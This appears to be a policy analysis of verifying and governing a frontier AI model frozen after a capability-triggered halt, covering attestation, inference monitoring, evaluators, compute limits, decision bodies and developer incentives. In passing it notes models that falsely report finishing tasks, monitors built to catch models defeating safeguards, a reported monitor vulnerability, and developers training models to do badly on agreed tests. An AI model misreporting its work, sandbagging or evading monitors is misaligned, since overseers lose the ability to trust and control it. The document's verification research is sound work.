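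A bandwidth limit between groups of chips needs little more than slower network connections and regular cable inspections. It would become less effective if training came to need less communication, and Barnett notes that leading AI companies are publishing research on such methods. It also doesn't restrict training inside a single group. By the draft treaty's conversion figures, a group of 128 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in about nine days, which allows a good deal of fine-tuning. To protect a frozen model, inspectors would have to combine the bandwidth limit with measurements of what each group is doing.

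### Which model is running?

Inspectors could check how an operator uses its models by rerunning some of the models' jobs. The operator records each job's input, settings and output, along with a hash of the model's weights. Inspectors then choose jobs at random and rerun them on computers they trust. If the operator attributed the triggering model's answer to an older model, the rerun answer won't match.

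The sample can be small. If one declared job in 1,000 is false, checking 3,000 random jobs gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one. But the inspectors need a secure copy of the weights and a record of the random numbers used to choose each word, and they must allow for differences in how chips round numbers. They also have to confirm that the declared jobs account for nearly all the work the chips could have done. If the chips ran at full power for 24 hours and the declared jobs take 18, the operator must account for the other six. Scher and colleagues include re-running among their treaty's methods, but they describe AI verification research in general as at an early stage.

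The other way is hardware attestation, in which the chip certifies what it is running. It computes a hash of the software and weights as they load, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Inspectors check the signature and compare the hash with a list of approved models. This would suit a frozen model well, because any change to the weights would change the hash. The attestation would have to cover every file that affects the output, including adapters, which can change the model's behavior without changing the original weights.

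Attestation requires a key that nobody can extract and a manufacturer that both sides trust. Scher points out that proving which model a chip is running is also difficult while so much AI hardware and software is proprietary. Drawing on a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues expect that developing on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that fears getting caught will take two to five years. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two. Less secure versions could be ready within months, so a six-month halt that began now would have to rely on those or on on-site inspectors.

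*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would let an operator prove facts about its workloads. If the proofs covered nearly all the significant work in a data centre, the operator could show that no significant forbidden work had taken place there. The proofs would reveal nothing about data centres without such chips. Jia says the design is still at an early stage.

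Once chips can prove which model they are running, an agreement could restrict them to approved models. Scher prefers a list of allowed models to a list of banned ones, because it is hard to show that a given model couldn't do forbidden research. The closest precedent is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record. Even if the restriction worked, an exemption for safety research would put the triggering model on the allowed list for some chips, and inspectors would still have to find out what staff were doing with it.

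### Why purpose is harder to check

Suppose an engineer asks the frozen model to find tasks that it falsely claims to have finished, and to write 500 more like them. A safety researcher could use the new tasks to test models for honesty, and the training team could use them in reinforcement learning to make the next model better at finishing its work. The request, the chips and the output are identical in both cases, and the engineer may not know who will use the tasks.

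Reviewers can classify a project from its plan, but inspectors have to check whether staff followed it. In this example, inspectors would learn more by tracing the 500 tasks than by studying the request.

This is one reason to accept Scher and colleagues' view that dangerous inference is much harder to detect than the training of a new model. They point out that AI companies already monitor inference for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how complete that monitoring is, or whether it would stay reliable with more capable models. A request to repair training code is also harder to spot than one about a dangerous virus, because it resembles an AI company's ordinary work.

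Scher and Thiergart avoid having to verify how a model is used by checking only for large training runs. They would rather ban dangerous development and use directly, but consider this intractable while people understand the dangers so poorly. Checking for training is a reasonable substitute before anyone has built a dangerous model, but it is not enough after a capability-triggered halt, when the model already exists.

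### Mechanisms that could reveal the purpose

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. Some are for finding secret projects, and others for monitoring known organisations and their chips. The table covers those most relevant to a frozen model that a known developer is allowed to use.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Limits that Scher identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of inference content | Classifiers check all prompts, tool use and outputs | It covers only monitored chips, and somebody might disguise the work |
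| AI-assisted code review | An AI system screens code, experiment logs and research documents | Inspectors must know that every necessary review takes place and that the reviewing system is competent and trustworthy |
| Review of new training | Inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in training code | It can't reach secret data centres |
| Employee-monitoring software | Inspectors oversee software on researchers' work devices | Companies use such software already, but not with outside inspectors in charge |
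| Records on request | The developer keeps notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs for inspectors | The evidence is weaker than an auditor on site could provide |
| Signed statements | Five or more employees from different divisions declare that no forbidden research is under way | A highly competent cheat could get around it |
| Tests for unexplained gains | Outsiders test whether the developer's models have improved more than they should have | Testers need access to the models, and the results can only justify further investigation |

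Interviews and whistleblowers could supplement all of these methods. Scher proposes that inspectors ask researchers whether they have done forbidden work, as chemical weapons inspectors can interview staff at the sites they visit. The answers are most useful when inspectors can compare them with records. But a researcher may not know how somebody else used the results.

Whistleblowers should be more useful for detecting forbidden uses than for finding a hidden copy of the weights, because using a model to speed up research for several months involves a whole team. But they need a clear rule about which uses are permitted, because an engineer who thinks the 500 tasks are safety research would have no reason to report them.

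For known organisations, Scher considers automated methods such as code review and inference monitoring the best options. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and signed statements would be easier to introduce, while most methods for checking how chips are used need more research first. Scher also notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. This difference matters more as models do more of the research.

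The review of new training could catch some violations after the fact. Suppose the developer's first training run after the halt uses a better method of ordering the data, one the developer never registered or published. Inspectors would have good reason to think that work on training methods took place during the halt. They couldn't easily tell whether a person or the frozen model had found the improvement. That would matter under a rule that restricted only the model, but not under a ban on all capabilities research.

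### When the model can run on a few chips

Under a limit on training, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A model that has triggered a halt might run on 16. At about 700 watts each, 16 H100s draw around 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, while 100,000 draw about 70 megawatts.

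Barnett thinks the need to monitor such small clusters might make a catastrophically dangerous model prohibitively difficult to contain. How widely monitoring must extend depends partly on where the weights are. If they have stayed on the developer's machines, inspectors can begin there. If somebody has taken a copy, or may have taken one before monitoring began, monitoring has to cover every cluster large enough to run the model.

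Small clusters are a more immediate problem after a halt triggered by biological danger than after one triggered by automated AI research, because a single copy of the model could help somebody design a pathogen. A single copy would add far less to automated AI research than the 6,000 or so that the hypothetical developer could run on its freed chips. A secret project with several hundred chips would still be worrying after either kind of halt.

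Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. Today, most secret AI research would need both chips and human experts. Once a model can do the experts' work, a secret project needs mainly chips, and there are fewer insiders who might report it.

### What OpenAI's monitoring covers

The system OpenAI described in August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, gives some idea of what monitoring requires. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

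The system must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also had to cover all of Astra's other inference with tools. Previously, OpenAI concentrated on the internal use of its frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A serious violation could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it. An hour is a long time during a break-in but matters little for capabilities research, where gains build up over months.

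Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers, although the figure varies considerably between workloads. A large developer can handle that increase. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computation it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so we can't tell from the 20% figure how much of the company's work is monitored.

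OpenAI built the system to catch a model that steals data, damages something, gains unauthorized access or tries to defeat its safeguards. A researcher who openly uses Astra to improve a training algorithm does none of these things. To enforce a rule about purpose, OpenAI would have to make the system flag capabilities research as well, and extend it to work done without tools. Scher thinks adding AI research to a company's prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything would be very hard.

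The alerts also go to OpenAI's own staff. An outside inspector would need to receive them too, and to test the system independently. METR and Redwood Research found a vulnerability in OpenAI's monitoring, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own assurance that its monitoring works.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators working inside the company could combine several of these methods. They could read logs, talk to researchers and ask why a safety project needed so many chips. Scher compares them to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Each plant has two, according to Scher and colleagues.

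A small team could detect fairly common violations by reading a random sample of sessions. Suppose staff have 10,000 sessions a day with the frozen model, 1% of the sessions break the rules, and evaluators read 50 at random each day. If the evaluators recognise every violation they read, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one in a five-day week. If they recognise only one in five, they need 20 working days to have an 86% chance. They would be much less likely to find a rare violation, and they could not detect any violation missing from the log.

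Evaluators need to choose their own samples and see how the company divides its computation. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of that division, which an evaluator with a legal right to the information could have insisted on. Nuclear inspectors work for the regulator, so a plant can't end an inspection that becomes inconvenient. Evaluators who have access only at the company's invitation are in a weaker position, however competent they are.

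### Keeping secrets from rivals

Anyone who can tell whether code contains a better training method can probably also learn the method. Inspectors from a rival country could take the method back to their own country, and evaluators could take it to a competitor they later join. Scher's version of automated code review would reduce this risk by telling human inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules, without showing them the code, but both sides would first have to trust the reviewing system.

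Power measurements reveal far less than code review, and attestation can disclose little beyond an approved model's identity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests isolating some data centres completely, so that only short, verifiable statements about compliance leave them. This works for claims about which model ran or how much computation it used, but to verify a claim about purpose, a person or an automated system still has to read the model's work.

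Under the draft treaty, officials could rely more on automated methods at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might consider this unfair. At a military data centre, satellite images and power records could help show how large the site is, but not what officers use the model for.

Monitoring can also violate the privacy of people unconnected to the halt, since classifiers that check all inference process customers' medical questions and legal documents. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms for surveillance or political repression. Keeping the frozen model on a separate cluster without customers would avoid much of this risk.

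### Rules that inspectors could check

"The developer may use the model only for safety research" is not a rule that inspectors can check as it stands. An agreement could keep it as a legal prohibition, so that employees know what to report and courts can punish violations. For inspections, it should add narrower rules:

- **The model runs only on a named cluster of a fixed size.** Inspectors can count the chips, measure their power use and control the network connections.
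- **Nobody changes the weights, except in copies for registered projects.** Inspectors can compare hashes and look for signs of training.
- **The developer logs every session and sends the inspectors a hash of the log each day.** They can then choose sessions to read or re-run, and the developer can't alter the log unnoticed.
- **Only named staff use the model, each on a registered project with a limit on computation.** Evaluators can compare the log with the plans.
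- **Outputs stay on the cluster until a reviewer releases them.** Inspectors can check what left and who received it, though not everything that a researcher remembers.

The limit on the cluster's size may be the most effective safeguard, because it works even when inspectors misjudge a project's purpose. If the hypothetical developer may use only 512 chips and each copy of the model needs 16, it can run 32 copies at once instead of 6,000. Even if all 32 were used for forbidden capabilities research, they would speed it up far less than 6,000 would. The limit would also restrict legitimate safety research, so reviewers might have to raise it for a good project. It would give little protection if the model had triggered the halt because it could help someone make a biological weapon, since one copy could be enough.

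## Who would decide, and how would the rule change behaviour?

Inspectors can limit staff to a 512-chip cluster and a list of approved projects, but someone has to write the list, approve changes to it and eventually decide whether to release, keep or destroy the model. An agreement could give that power to the developer, its government, a joint body of states or an independent technical agency. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

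| Decider | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hours | Knows the model best, but less about who might attack or misuse it | It paid for the model and wants to use it | The chief executive decides |
| Its government | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Has intelligence on attackers, but few people who understand the model | It may want the model for its own agencies, or want its companies to stay ahead | The head of government decides, unless a court or legislature intervenes |
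| Joint body of states with vetoes | Months or longer | Knows what its members choose to share | Each member favours its own companies | Whatever rule already applies continues |
| Independent technical agency | Weeks, if it already has access | Good, if developers have to cooperate | Its staff may have worked for a developer, or hope to | Its director or a majority of its board decides |

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps this arrangement, but requires the board and the trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on how much risk other companies' AI already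 creates. Outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationship with anyone there, sometimes have to comment publicly but cannot block a decision.

Governments can also act quickly. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, but according to Anthropic, it did so because of a bypass that gave attackers nothing new. An agency with its own testers might have noticed that sooner. But countries may be reluctant to leave the whole decision to experts, because they may weigh the risks differently.

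The developer could be required to seal the model as soon as testers confirm the result. A technical agency could then approve safety research, so that small projects don't have to wait for diplomats. Governments could keep control of irreversible decisions, such as destroying or publishing the weights.

### What applies until somebody decides

Suppose the invented developer's halt lasts 180 days, and a joint body takes 90 days to agree on a complete ban on using the model. If staff may use the model until the body decides, the ban prevents only half the use it was meant to prevent, and if the body never agrees, staff can use the model throughout the halt. If the model has to stay sealed until the body decides, a deadlock keeps it sealed.

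When every member has a veto, a country that likes the interim rule can keep it by refusing every alternative. The developer's government would probably want continued use, and a rival government would want sealed storage. The interim rule could therefore matter more than the final one, as it has for smallpox. The remaining smallpox stocks still exist because governments keep putting off a decision on whether to destroy them.

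Anthropic's 2025 policy had an unusually specific interim rule for a model that needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide. The two executives could approve temporary measures that gave equivalent protection, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that wasn't possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from users or, if it could not protect the weights from theft, "delete model weights". It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely. The rule remained in force until February 2026, so for over three months it conflicted with Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of every model it had released.

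The best interim rule is probably to keep a model that has triggered a halt in sealed storage, except for the tests that the decision-maker needs. A rival could abuse this rule by refusing to decide, so the agreement could pass the decision to the technical agency after, say, six months.

### What a developer gains by testing less or hurrying

The rule also affects what developers do before anything triggers a halt. Suppose the hypothetical developer could earn $700 million by selling a model just under the limit. If it crosses the limit, it can report this at once or wait three months, during which internal use is worth $150 million. If it waits, it has a 20% chance of getting caught, in which case it pays a $500 million fine and loses any payment or contract it would otherwise have received. The table gives its expected income in millions of dollars, excluding training costs, which it has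 already paid.

| Rule for a model over the limit | Stop just short | Cross and report at once | Cross and report late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it and pay nothing | 700 | 0 | 50 |
| Seal it and pay $500 million | 700 | 500 | 450 |
| Award an exclusive government contract worth $1.5 billion | 700 | 1,500 | 1,250 |

Under the destruction rule, the developer does best by stopping short, which is partly what the limit is for. But it could also stop short only on paper, by training a model that does badly on the agreed tests and well at everything else. If it crosses by accident, it earns more by reporting late. In general, waiting pays if

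b > p(F + R)

where b is the gain from waiting, p the chance of getting caught, F the fine and R the reward for reporting promptly.

The developer may also prefer not to know whether its finished model is over the limit. Suppose it puts the chance at 30%. If it tests the model honestly under the destruction rule, its expected income is 70% of $700 million, or $490 million. If it skips the test and sells the model, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a violation, its expected income is $628 million after the fine and lost sales. Compensation of $500 million would raise the expected income from honest testing to $640 million, slightly more than from skipping the test. Because that margin is small, outsiders should run the tests at fixed points in training instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

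An exclusive contract makes crossing the limit the most profitable choice by far. Every rival would also want to cross it first, since only one could win the contract. A government that needs the model for defensive work could instead pay only the cost of running it, or let several companies compete for the work.

### Compensation, reporting and rivals

In this example, compensation has to exceed $460 million to make honest testing worthwhile for the developer, but stay below $700 million so that the developer doesn't gain by crossing the threshold on purpose. Without compensation, the fine for a hidden violation would have to exceed $2.8 billion, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

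Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying a company for building something dangerous. A fund that all large developers paid into would partly address that objection. The fund could also exclude any training done after the first test result that came close to the limit, so that a careless developer bore some of the cost.

A developer that stops and reports within a day or so shouldn't face a penalty merely for crossing the limit, though it should remain liable for any harm the model has done. Employees who report breaches need protection too. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient and promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In February, Anthropic (2026) gave staff an updated reporting policy that added an informal way to ask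 whether something might be a breach. These reports concern Anthropic's own policy and go to people in the company. Under a shared limit, staff would also need someone outside the company to report to.

Rival companies need to face the same tests and consequences. Otherwise, a company that tests thoroughly finds more problems and loses more models than one that doesn't. If every company must halt, but the one that triggered the halt can keep using its model for research, that company gains a lead that the others aren't allowed to try to close. Barring the triggering model from capabilities research for the whole halt removes most of that advantage.

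### Conditions for ending a halt

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in nine arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None has criteria for deciding that the agreement has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly set rules for countries that want to leave early. Several allow this only after "extraordinary events", a condition that can cause disputes. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

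Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computation used in training. It judges possible conditions for raising or lifting the cap by four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks the real risk, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
2. Sovereignty: each country keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
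3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether somebody has met the condition.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

The table gives Finke's ratings, along with a way each condition could go wrong.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limits continue | Medium | Low | High | Medium | The limits outlast the danger |
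| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High | Developers prepare for the date and lobby against renewal |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | Countries dispute whether the events justify leaving |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Somebody stages an incident to prolong the limits |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low | A country whose participation is essential refuses to join |
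| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Governments disagree with the experts who judge it |

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building one could leave before it was finished.

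Five years gives researchers a realistic amount of time, but if extending the limits requires everyone's agreement, any one country can end them by refusing. Finke also suggests letting a subset of members approve the next phase, which would reduce this problem.

Four months is also too short if a country has a sealed triggering model, because it could run the model as soon as it left, without building anything. An agreement that covers existing weights could require them to stay with an outside custodian after a country withdraws. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to chips, which a departing country would have to give up or disable.

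### Pachocki's limit and milestone

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed keeping a limit in place until developers reached "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone, according to Exame (2026), is an alternative to the current systems that check a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

He would base the limit partly on perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for four tokens in a row. Their product is 1/16 and the fourth root of that is 1/2, so the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

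perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. The range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, corresponds to about 2. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. He hasn't specified a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

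Perplexity has one practical advantage over tests of particular skills. Developers can track it continuously during pre-training, so they can see a limit approaching. But Pachocki himself lists four problems with it, as Mint's *Explained* reports:

- Developers use different training data and test texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code.
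- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and small improvements near that floor may bring large gains in ability.

The most serious problem for a halt is that the measure omits later improvements, so a developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and then make the model much more capable through post-training. Choosing a limit is also hard because the lowest possible log perplexity is unknown. If it were 0.60, for example, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would close half of the remaining gap, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half of what was left. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures and agree on common standards for evaluation and transparency.

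Finke's criteria count a monitoring milestone as progress in preparedness, which tracks the risk well but is harder to verify than an end date. Somebody would have to judge whether the new monitor works, and the developer that built it would have the most to gain from a favourable judgement. If the triggering model were still in storage, independent testers could check whether the monitor catches the behaviour that caused the halt. Passing that test wouldn't guarantee that the monitor would work on a more capable successor.

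Altman supports the proposal and links it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies and President Trump signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A limit adopted under the accord would therefore depend on each company continuing to support it.

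### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

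1. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
2. The American government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level.
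3. No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it clearly leads with a highly capable model but cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and this commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, and in November it postponed a training run.

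The argument about rivals is reasonable for a pause in training. It is less convincing for the old rule on deleting weights that Anthropic couldn't protect, at least when the model is more capable than anything a thief could get elsewhere. The new policy's section on when Anthropic would delay its work doesn't mention sealing or deleting weights.

Some people had relied on the old promise. One critic, replying to the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

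Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should publish early, imperfect frameworks and keep improving them, because waiting for mature research could take decades. Frequent revision makes sense for testing methods, which soon become outdated, but it works badly for rules about what happens to a model that already exists, because the company would know how much money a change in the rule was worth.

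Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company can publish them on the day they take effect. A developer with a similar procedure could loosen its rule in the same week a model crossed the limit. An agreement could keep that model under the old rule by applying any looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change.

### What the United States and China agreed

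Anthropic's argument about rivals would be much weaker if an agreement also bound those rivals. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next talks are due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". Neither commitment gives a government or a joint body any authority over a model's weights.

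The White House announcement also left open when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover and what information the countries would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive AI governance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the countries would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. They might therefore never discuss a model that failed a laboratory test but harmed nobody.

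The two governments could still use the channel to tell each other that a model had triggered a halt, what its hash was, and where the developer had sealed it. They would need to hear about the model first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that both countries would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on when to notify each other. To cover models that trigger a halt, companies would have to report failed tests as well as accidents.
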